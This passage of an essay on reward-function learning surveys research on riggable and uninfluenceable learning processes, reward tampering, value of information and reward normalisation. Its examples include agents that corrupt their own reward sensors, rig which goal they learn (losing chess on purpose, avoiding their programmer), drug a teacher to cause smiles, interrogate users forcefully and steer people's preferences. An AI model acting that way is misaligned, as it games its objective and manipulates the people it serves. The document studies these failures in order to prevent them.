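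Some tampering also passes the test. In the neutral chess position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor that is stuck at 0 or swaps 1 and −1 still shows exactly what C predicts. Everitt and Hutter list both faults as permitted after a loss too, but their definition rules them out there, because the stuck sensor shows 0, which neither candidate allows, and the swapped one shows 1 with probability 2/3 where C requires 1/3. Still, a permitted action could leave the agent with a broken sensor, and the proof shows only that the agent has no incentive to take such an action. Everitt and Hutter consider accidental tampering implausible in most cases, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort. Their result also doesn't rule out somebody else tampering with the agent.

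They prove this for an agent that acts once, and leave longer sequences to later work. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study false readings over many steps, without the consistency constraint. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot has no more reason to suspect this reading than the one it gets for baking cakes. If any reading could be false in any way, no agent can reliably tell which states are good.

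Some restrictions on the faults don't help much. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that aims at the true reward and treats readings only as evidence. They construct environments in which at most two states give false readings and high rewards are common. In the worst case, the agent still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be faulty, it eventually loses 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. It fails because it has too little evidence, not because it steers its evidence towards an easy goal. It can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, where the same fault can corrupt every reading, so it could settle in the shower without trying to tamper with its readings.

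The agent does better if it can learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for example from stories or from a person's careful evaluation. If at most q states distort what the agent hears, it can determine a state's true reward by majority vote among reports received in more than 2q different states. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time. The assumption that only a limited number of states distort reports suits sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is, but it suits human error less well, because a person who is wrong about the shower may give the same answer wherever the agent asks.

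## Which learning rules can an agent steer, and which can it not?

Designers who want to prevent steering need a test that covers levers, forged readings and well-chosen informants. It can be hard to tell from a learning rule whether an agent can steer it. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that somebody has tossed and left on a rock. An agent can visit the coin in an hour, and its goal depends on which side is up an hour after that. The agent can steer this rule, because it can choose which side is up when it visits. Yet the rule looks like a prior followed by an update, since the agent starts with a probability of one half for each goal and becomes certain once it has seen the coin. The updating rule works equally well whether or not the agent moves the coin.

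### Two properties of a learning process

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that distinguish looking at the coin from turning it over. In their framework, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over them. Any rule that gives P(R | h) for every complete history h counts as a learning process, even one in which the agent writes down a goal of its choice and then adopts whatever it reads there.

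The stricter of the two properties is being uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers decide in advance how probable each reward function is in each environment μ, and write this as P(R | μ). The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is probably in, and its view of the reward function follows from that:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), for every R and every complete history h

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some choice of P(R | μ) makes this equation true. The agent's actions then affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which environment it is in. For example, the learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago. It is influenceable if the agent is told to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, because the agent can write the contents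 itself.

The weaker property is being unriggable. Let e(h) be the average reward function after history h, with each candidate weighted by its probability:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, both at the start and from any later point. This condition is close to conservation of expected ethics, but it concerns only the average function, not the probability of each candidate.

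Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reason is short. No policy can change the agent's expected probability for any environment, because these are ordinary beliefs about a fixed fact. The probabilities of the reward functions are weighted sums of those beliefs, so no policy can change them on average either. (The terms vary between papers. Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for a process whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

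Unriggability also lets designers use standard methods that credit each reward as it arrives. The lever robot's plan depended on whether its designers scored it by its final goal or by its goal at each moment. According to *Reward function learning*, these two ways of scoring lead to the same choices if the learning process is unriggable. For example, a robot might cook while the cooking goal has a probability of one half, and its owner might later tell it which goal is correct. Scoring the cooking at the time gives it half credit, while scoring it at the end gives it full credit or none with equal probability, so the expected score is the same.

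### A child with two parents

In the paper's main example, a child chooses between a banker function, which always gives a reward of 10, and a doctor function, which always gives a reward of 1. The child can ask either the mother or the father, each of whom will answer "banker" or "doctor", and adopts the reward function that parent names. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers.

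Whether the child can steer this rule depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
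| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the designers can assign the banker function to the environment where both say "banker" and the doctor function to the one where both say "doctor". The child then only learns which environment it is in, whichever parent it asks.

If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really a learning process.

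The process is still influenceable in the independent case, even though the banker function has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. This is because no reward function can be assigned to the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" is certain of the banker function, but can't tell this environment from the one where both parents say "banker". The banker function must therefore have a probability of 1 in both. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" is certain of the doctor function, so by the same reasoning the banker function must also have a probability of 0 in the first environment, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career, although the child can't predict which career each choice will lead to.

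That protection lasts only while the agent can't predict what people will say, so a rule that is unriggable for one agent may be riggable for another that knows more. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, where the infant answers at random and the robot believes whichever answer it hears first. The process is unriggable if the robot can't predict either answer, but riggable if it already knows what the adult will say. In that case, if the robot starts by giving each task a probability of one half, asking the adult shifts the expected result, and if it starts with the adult's view, asking the infant shifts it.

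### A coin toss before a game of chess

An agent can also exploit an unriggable process without knowing any answers in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent may press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the two sides.

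The button leaves the average unchanged, so the process is unriggable. The agent gets the white function on heads if it hasn't pressed the button and on tails if it has, and the probability is one half either way. But an agent that has pressed the button always holds the function that favours its opponent. The agent therefore presses the button and loses on purpose, because losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one.

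The agent changes when each goal applies but not how often, as it did with the source that was about to reveal that the moral value was the hard one. An uninfluenceable rule would make the reward function depend only on the coin, so pressing the button would achieve nothing.

### How close the two properties are

Despite this example, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are nearly equivalent. For every unriggable learning process, there is an uninfluenceable one, with its own set of environments and prior, that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every complete history. Because this average function determines how the agent values its plans, both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

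The child with independent parents shows how the construction works. No assignment of the banker or doctor function fits, but an assignment of mixtures does:

| Answers the parents would give | Reward function assigned to this environment |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the functions in the top two rows is the banker function, as the original rule requires. Other assignments work too, such as twice the banker function if both parents say "banker", twice the doctor function if both say "doctor", and zero if they disagree.

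So we can describe the child as learning a fact about the world, but the fact is odd. If both parents favour banking, the "correct" reward function in this table penalises success as a doctor, even though nobody asked for that penalty.

Sometimes the equation holds only if impossible environments are included. Suppose the parents write their answers down beforehand, the child chooses one parent, and both answers are then revealed to the child, who follows the chosen parent. The child now knows which environment it is in, but two children in the same environment could still end up with different reward functions if they choose different parents. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add twelve impossible environments to the four possible ones. In these, the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the 16 environments gets a probability of 1/16, and the impossible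 ones offset each other so that the predictions are correct.

This makes the theorem a weaker guarantee of good behaviour. The chess process is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal policy. An agent with that counterpart would also press the button and lose on purpose. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour is consistent with learning some fixed fact about its environment, but that fact may have little to do with what the designers wanted it to learn.

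### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes allow something worse. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs one point under both reward functions:

| | Banker function | Doctor function | Score by the function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

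Both reward functions give a higher score for asking the father. The child still asks the mother, because doing so earns 9 under the banker function, while asking the father earns only 1 under the doctor function. The child would accept any penalty below 9 points for asking her.

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to a second policy if every reward function the learning process might select ranks all of the first policy's possible outcomes below all of the second's. The lever robot sacrificed reward in this way when it walked across the flat to justify having cooked.

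Under an unriggable process, an optimal agent never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate function. For each candidate, we can choose a threshold below every score the better plan might get and above every score the worse plan might get. The better plan's expected score is then above the average threshold, and the worse plan's is below it. Because the process is unriggable, the average threshold is the same for both plans, so the agent must value the better plan more highly.

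Armstrong and colleagues prove a converse for riggable processes: a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of it makes the agent's optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the process's reward functions with others, in a way that preserves mixtures, without changing which evidence points to which label.

The proof constructs the relabelling from a point where two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. Every riggable process has such a point. The new reward functions all give exactly one point less after a than after b, and nothing after any other action. The proof sets the amounts so that the average function the agent gets by choosing a gives 1 after a, while the one it gets by choosing b gives 0 after b. The agent chooses a and scores 1, although every new function would have given a point more for b. The child's penalty has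 this pattern, with asking the mother as a and asking the father as b.

Not every riggable agent will waste reward. Without the penalty, the child's process is just as riggable, but asking the mother makes nothing worse under either function. However, the theorem shows that the form of a riggable learning rule can't by itself prevent waste. Only the particular reward functions in the process can keep the agent from a plan that is worse by every standard it might adopt, and a designer who uses a learning process presumably doesn't know yet which reward functions are right.

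### Experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the child's choice as a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother stands two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under the banker function, is one square to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, is one square to the south. Both functions subtract 0.1 for each turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. Until then, each function has a probability of one half. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

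They trained the agents by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. There were 36 situations, made up of twelve squares and three states of belief. The agents took a random action a tenth of the time, and each set-up ran 1000 times. As a benchmark, a second agent used an uninfluenceable version of the process, in which the correct reward function is whichever one the mother would name if asked. Judged by that standard, the policies the agents learned are worth the following:

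| What the parents would say | Plan of the standard agent | Its value by the agent's own reckoning | Its true value | Value of the benchmark agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
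| Same answer from both | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the benchmark agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent also gets there, but takes five turns instead of one because it first has to collect an answer that is already certain. It loses 0.4 under both reward functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, just as the agent in the cake example avoided its programmer. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for one turn. It values asking the father and fetching the stethoscope at only 0.7. So it takes the money, which is worth nothing under the doctor function, and its true reward is −0.1.

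With independent answers, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to earn 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half, or 5.2 on average. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3. The true average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. Although this learning process is unriggable, the agent loses more than half of the value it could have had by walking two squares further to ask the mother. It loses this value because its learning rule gives it no reason to prefer the parent who is right, not because it favours the easy goal.

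Anyone can calculate these values by hand, so the experiments add little to the theory. But they show that an agent can exploit its learning process without understanding it, since Q-learning found the evasive policy by trial and error. The true values depend on the designers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, asking him would have been the correct policy in the independent case.

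### Does an uninfluenceable process protect the teacher?

In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the researcher Koen Holtman agreed with the paper's general observations about the pitfalls but called its mathematical route "most likely a dead end". If a reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens, the process is unriggable. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

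The example meets the definitions, because the equation for an uninfluenceable process holds trivially if the designers assign the smile function to every environment. The agent isn't steering its learning, since the smile function is already certain and the drug can't make it more so. The definition constrains how the agent comes to have a reward function, not what that function rewards. Armstrong had made a similar point in *Reward function learning*, warning that a process is uninfluenceable even if it never learns anything, or if it finds out what the adult wants and then does the opposite.

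If smiles are only evidence of what the teacher wants, an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process and an accurate model of the teacher knows that a drugged smile is uninformative, so it gains nothing by using the drug. But if the reward function counts smiles, the drug is an efficient way to earn reward. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering separately from tampering with the information that the reward function receives about the world. If the designers meant to reward contentment and used smiles to measure it, drugging the teacher would corrupt that information, and preventing this would require a separate remedy.

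Holtman's point extends beyond his example. For any learning process, riggable or not, define a single reward function R* that gives each history the score the agent would have given itself, which is the bracketed sum in Dewey's formula. An agent that starts with R* has nothing to learn, so its process is trivially uninfluenceable. Yet it makes the same choices as the original agent, including any refusal to ask questions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from R* whether the original process was riggable, and say their paper is about bad learning processes, not bad reward functions or bad behaviour. Designers therefore can't conclude that an agent will behave well merely because its learning process is uninfluenceable. They also need to know that the candidate reward functions are reasonable.

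Holtman is therefore right that the property is not enough, but calling it a "dead end" seems too strong. In the grid, where both candidate functions were sensible, making the process uninfluenceable stopped the agent from avoiding questions and from choosing whom to ask based on how far away they were.

Even with good candidates, an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process still has a reason to gather information, and it may do this in ways people dislike. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out more about the user's preferences. The agent is trying to get an answer sooner, whatever that answer is.

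Holtman also worried that if people's answers depend on what the agent does, a prior that treats them as independent makes strange assumptions about the world, which might lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. He couldn't illustrate this to his own satisfaction. The twelve impossible environments are arguably an example of such assumptions. They do no harm because the construction guarantees the same predictions and optimal behaviour as before, but a designer who simply assumed that answers were fixed would have no such guarantee.

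*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) models an agent's planning separately from its learning. It describes agents that work out the best action in an imagined world that their designers have deliberately made different from the real one, and then take that action in the real world. One of these agents has a terminal through which people can revise its reward function, and the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people.

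### People whose preferences change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that designers can decide which fact the agent should learn, such as the mother's answer. Later work has mostly questioned whether a suitable fact exists, rather than the theorems themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI system itself. In its model, each possible state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions affect which state comes next.

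In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He rates this at −100 in his original state of mind and at 100 afterwards. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at the time, influencing him gives a higher total score over any period longer than two steps. This closely resembles a riggable process, since the system gains by moving Bob to a reward function that it can satisfy.

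If the designers fix the reward function at the start, using Bob's original preferences, the system cannot change which function counts, and it leaves him alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that a fixed function can also reward influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. A system that maximises his initial reward function will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then rates each step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of pursuing the best outcome by his original standard. The system may also prevent a change in preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and lead him back if he recovers.

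Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve and find that all of them either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. The condition is far more demanding than the guarantee that comes with unriggability, which excludes a plan only if some other plan is certain to beat it under every function.

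Carroll and colleagues use these small, hypothetical examples to show that each approach can fail, not to estimate how often it would. They assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions affect people, so the difficulty isn't a lack of information. Even an uninfluenceable learning process could still leave open whether the system should learn what Derek wants now or what he would want as a poet.

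Researchers still differ on whether to assume that a system can influence people's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses an assistant that works with a person over many rounds without observing the person's preferences directly. The preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the assistant cannot influence it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that systems shape what people want and believe, and proposes limits on this influence based on what it calls meta-preferences, which are people's views about which kinds of influence are acceptable. A designer would still have to find out what these are, and a system that can change someone's preferences might be able to change their meta-preferences too.

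## When is it right to favour the goal that is easier to satisfy?

An agent that can neither steer its evidence nor gather more may still pursue the easier of two goals, and this can be the right choice. Take the agent that can make one cake or three deaths, and suppose it has to act without learning anything further. Let p be its credence in the cake goal, meaning the probability it gives to that goal being correct. Baking has an expected reward of p × 1, and killing has (1 − p) × 3, so the agent should bake only if

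p > 3 × (1 − p), or p > 3/4

At 60% credence in cake, the agent kills three people even though it thinks cake is more likely to be the right goal. More generally, suppose an agent can choose a plan that scores A under one goal or a plan that scores B under another, and each plan scores zero under the other goal. The agent should pursue the first goal only if its credence in that goal is above B / (A + B).

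The same rule is sensible for a relief driver who has time for one trip and has lost the message naming the village that needs food. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it was the northern village and a 40% chance that it was the southern one, but the road north is so bad that she could carry only one crate there, compared with three to the south. Driving south delivers 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 needed crates on average, and driving north delivers 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She drives south because she expects to do more good there, while remaining 60% confident that the north needs the food. She would be biased if she came to believe that the south needed it because the road was better, or if she ignored a phone call that might name the north.

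The driver can make this comparison because a crate feeds as many people in either village. In the cake example, we have to assume that a death under one function is worth as much as a cake under the other, and that the cake function gives deaths no weight. If it subtracted 10 points for each death, killing would be worth −30p + 3 × (1 − p), and the agent would bake whenever p, its credence in the cake function, was above 3/34, or about 9%. So an agent has much less reason to gamble on an easy goal if its other candidate functions penalise the harm that the gamble could do.

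### When a question is worth asking

If the correct goal is a fixed fact, a free and truthful answer never lowers the expected reward. Let P(k) be the probability of hearing answer k, and let E[R | a, k] be the expected reward of action a after that answer, averaged over the candidate reward functions. Then

not asking = maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × E[R | a, k]

asking = Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ E[R | a, k]

An agent that asks can choose the best action for each answer, while an agent that doesn't ask must choose a single action for all of them. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, which proves the claim. The sums are equal only if one action is among the best for every answer.

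The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was asking why someone betting on a horse should use a probability based on more evidence rather than one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. He answered that a person who maximises expected utility does at least as well, on average, by looking at the extra evidence before betting.

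In the cake example at even credence, the answer adds 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent is right not to ask if the downside of asking is greater than 0.5. At credence p, asking is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, and not asking is worth the larger of p and 3 × (1 − p). The gain from asking is therefore p up to the threshold of 3/4, and 3 × (1 − p) above it. The answer is worth most at the threshold, where the two actions have equal expected value, even though the agent is least certain of its goal at 50%.

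The conditions of Good's proof help to separate justified silence from the evasions described earlier. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would be free, but it would spoil the novel. In another of his examples, a reliable predictor fills two boxes with different amounts of money depending on whether she expects you to look out of the window before choosing, so looking is evidence of a smaller prize. The proof requires that asking change neither the facts nor the value of any action. The agent that avoided its programmer broke this requirement, because whether it asked determined which goal counted as correct.

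The proof also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result doesn't hold under the plausible decision rules for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 40% and 70%". This matters for value learning because designers may have no good grounds for giving a candidate goal an exact probability.

An agent also has less reason to ask a question when the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses a language model to list what the user might mean. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act if it knew the answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying.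 When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked less and relied on corrections, because asking first often led to no better result than acting and being corrected. That strategy suits a badly worded answer, but it wouldn't suit the agent in the cake example, whose mistake nobody could undo.

### Choosing which question to ask

A system with a limited budget of questions also needs a rule for choosing between them. One common rule picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the system's uncertainty the most. Researchers often measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Another rule picks the question that is expected to improve the system's later actions the most. For the question "cake or death?", the two measures behave differently:

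| Credence in cake | Information gained from the answer | Expected reward gained from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.3 |

The answer is equally informative at 25% and 75%, but it adds three times as much reward at 75%. At 25%, the agent already favours the easy goal, and the most it can learn is that it should have baked a single cake.

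The person also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that doesn't know what speed between 0 and 10 metres per second its owner wants. Volume removal, a popular method that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, would have the robot ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, but the owner can't tell these speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options maximises the method's objective, although its answer carries no information.

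They recommend measuring the information gained, which they split into two parts:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty when answering

If the two options are equally good under every candidate function, the robot and the person are each uncertain about the answer by 1 bit, so the robot learns nothing by asking. If half the candidates clearly favour one option and half the other, the robot is still uncertain by 1 bit but the person isn't uncertain at all, so the robot gains a full bit from the answer. Users in the experiments reported that questions chosen this way were easier. The robot can't choose questions by ease alone, though, because the easiest questions include those whose answers it already knows.

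*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this rule to learn from people's comparisons of two behaviours. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same two terms when a designer chooses between small sets of reward functions, and notes that the first term alone would select questions with noisy answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) instead looks for two paths, each ideal for a different possible user, for which mistaking one user for the other would have the worst results. These questions also tend to be easy, because the paths differ so much.

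Information about the reward function can be useless for choosing an action. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that can make only four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Both routes that could be best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four foods. Their method finds the two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then asks the question most informative about that difference. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly notes that an agent should never query the reward of a state it can't avoid.

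Other designs calculate the gain in reward directly. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) values a question by how much the answer is expected to raise the value of the best available action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with a version that sought information instead. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small language model, their assistant reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 after 5.6 questions, while the information-seeking version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. In a simulated kitchen, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Language models or programs simulated the users in these tests, so it is less clear how well the method would work with people.

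### How a hard goal can go unexamined

Choosing questions by expected reward has a drawback when one goal is hard to satisfy. Suppose a household robot has one free afternoon. Its owner wants the piano tuned, the floors swept or the windows washed, and each job is worthless if she wanted another. The robot is a poor piano tuner:

| Goal | Credence | Reward if the robot does this job and the goal is correct |
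|---|---|---|
| Tune the piano | 50% | 1 |
| Sweep the floors | 25% | 8 |
| Wash the windows | 25% | 8 |

If the robot asks nothing, its best choice is to sweep or wash, either of which has an expected reward of 0.25 × 8 = 2. It can ask only yes-or-no questions, and each one reduces its reward by 0.7. Asking "Do you want the floors swept?" would give less information than asking "Do you want the piano tuned?" (0.81 bits rather than 1), but it would raise the expected reward by more (2 rather than 0.5, before the 0.7 is deducted). The owner can answer both questions equally easily.

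A robot that chooses by expected reward asks about the floors. If the owner says no, it gives the piano goal a credence of two thirds and the windows goal one third. Washing the windows now has an expected reward of about 2.67. Asking about the piano would add about 0.67, slightly less than the penalty for asking, so the robot washes the windows. An owner who wanted her piano tuned gets clean windows every time, even though tuning the piano was always the most likely goal.

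The robot would accept an answer about the piano if it could get one without a penalty, so it isn't avoiding the truth. Its mistake is to consider one question at a time. It would do better to ask about the piano first and then, if the answer is no, about the floors. With that plan it always does the right job, and its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5, minus 1.05 for questions, which leaves 3.45, compared with 3.3 if it asks only about the floors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is short-sighted in this way, because looking several questions ahead takes a lot of computation.

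The mistake is larger if the owner will want the same job again. Over ten afternoons, knowing whether she cares about the piano could be worth ten times as much, while the 0.7 is deducted only once. *Active Reinforcement Learning* allows for this by letting the number of questions depend on how many episodes remain. The calculation also takes the robot's abilities as given, but an owner who learned that her robot was bad with pianos might hire a tuner.

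When the candidate goals belong to different people, the same rule can direct most of the questions towards people who are easy to serve. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) examines how to share the benefits of a limited feedback budget among different types of user. For language models, choosing questions carefully may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that selects comparisons by the model's uncertainty and then by the gap between predicted rewards, and found it hard to improve on random selection with the same budget.

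### The choice of scale

All these calculations depend on how the reward functions are scaled. If we multiply the cake function by ten, one cake is worth 10. At even credence, baking is then worth 5 and killing 1.5, so the agent bakes. The threshold falls from 75% to 3/13, or about 23%. *Cake, or death!* avoids this problem by assuming that the functions are already normalised, meaning put on a common scale.

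As with the banker and doctor functions, a person's behaviour doesn't reveal the right scale, and asking them doesn't help much. They can say how much better two cakes are than one, but only one of the candidate functions describes what they want, so they never weigh a cake under one function against a death under the other. Armstrong points out in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* that this problem arises even for a single agent unsure of its own utility function, with no one to bargain with or threaten it.

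Designers can sometimes use an item that appears in every candidate function as a common unit. The office assistant lost half a point for an interruption whichever document the user wanted, so an interruption could be the unit. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every function. However, if a dollar is worth very little under one function, this rule multiplies all that function's other rewards by an enormous factor. The commenter proposed using a broad basket of resources instead.

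The result can depend heavily on the shared item. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example from ethics in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. If we assume the two theories agree about worlds with one person, far more is at stake under the total theory in a world of billions, so it determines the answer to almost every question about population, even when we think the theory is unlikely to be true. If we instead assume they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory determines almost every answer.

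### Dividing by attainable value

When the functions share no suitable item, a simple approach is to divide each by the value the agent can get from it. The agent can get 1 from the cake function and 3 from the death function, so we divide the first by 1 and the second by 3. One cake and three deaths are then each worth 1 under their own functions. If the agent finds the two functions equally likely, each plan has an expected reward of 0.5. The threshold moves from 3/4 to 1/2, so the agent pursues whichever goal it considers more likely.

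This removes the easy goal's advantage, but also the good reason for favouring it. The relief driver would have to count one crate in the north as equal to three in the south, and would then take one crate to the likelier village. Or suppose an agent has 49% credence that its goal is to bake cakes and 51% that its goal is to cause deaths, and it can either bake 1,000 cakes or cause one death. After division, the agent would cause the death, because that option scores 0.51 against 0.49. Designers who already have a common scale for the goals should therefore keep it.

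The method also depends on where each function has its zero. For example, adding 100 to every reward under the cake function makes baking worth 101 and killing worth 100. Dividing by 101 shrinks the gap between them to about 0.01, and the agent then kills unless it is more than 99% confident that the cake function is correct. Min-max normalisation avoids this by dividing by the gap between the best and worst results the agent could bring about. In the original example, the worst result is 0 under both functions, so the tie remains.

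Armstrong's essay compares this method with four others. Of these, he most liked mean-max normalisation, which divides by the gap between the agent's best policy and the average of all its policies. That gap measures how far an agent pursuing the goal could improve on acting at random. In a later essay, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he still liked the idea but noted that a "random policy" isn't well defined. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets such methods in terms of how much an agent would give up in a trade. For min-max normalisation, this is how much the agent would give up to take control from an opponent with exactly the opposite goal.

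### Giving each goal an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which divides each function by the square root of its variance so that every function has the same spread. The variance is the average squared distance of a function's scores from their mean. The cake function scores the two options 1 and 0, so the mean and the square root of the variance are both 0.5. For the death function, both are 1.5. After division, the gap between the two options is 2 under either function, so equal credence in the two functions again produces a tie.

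Scaling reward functions to have equal variance is meant to give goals with equal credence equal influence on what the agent does. One way to measure a goal's influence is to raise its credence very slightly and calculate how much the agent's choice is expected to improve by that goal's own standard. Doubling a reward function doubles both the chance that the extra credence will change the choice and the size of the improvement when it does. Influence therefore grows with the square of the differences between options, and under some assumptions about which decisions the agent will face, it is equal when the variances are equal. A geometric argument, which measures how far each function is from one that is indifferent between all the options, gives the same answer.

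One can object that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, and that if one goal really involves higher stakes, giving it an equal say misrepresents it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. Their practical argument for equal say is that an extreme theory could otherwise dominate the decision. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views put the same value on a life, that tiny credence rules out lying even to save billions of people. A value learner with thousands of candidate functions could easily include one with similarly enormous numbers.

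### What normalisation costs

Every method of this kind makes the comparison depend on what else the agent could do. Armstrong notes that merely duplicating an option can change the result, and the cake example shows how. Let the agent also have the option of doing nothing, which scores 0 under both functions, and then let it choose between chocolate and vanilla cake, which the cake function values equally. At even credence:

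| Method | One kind of cake | Two kinds of cake |
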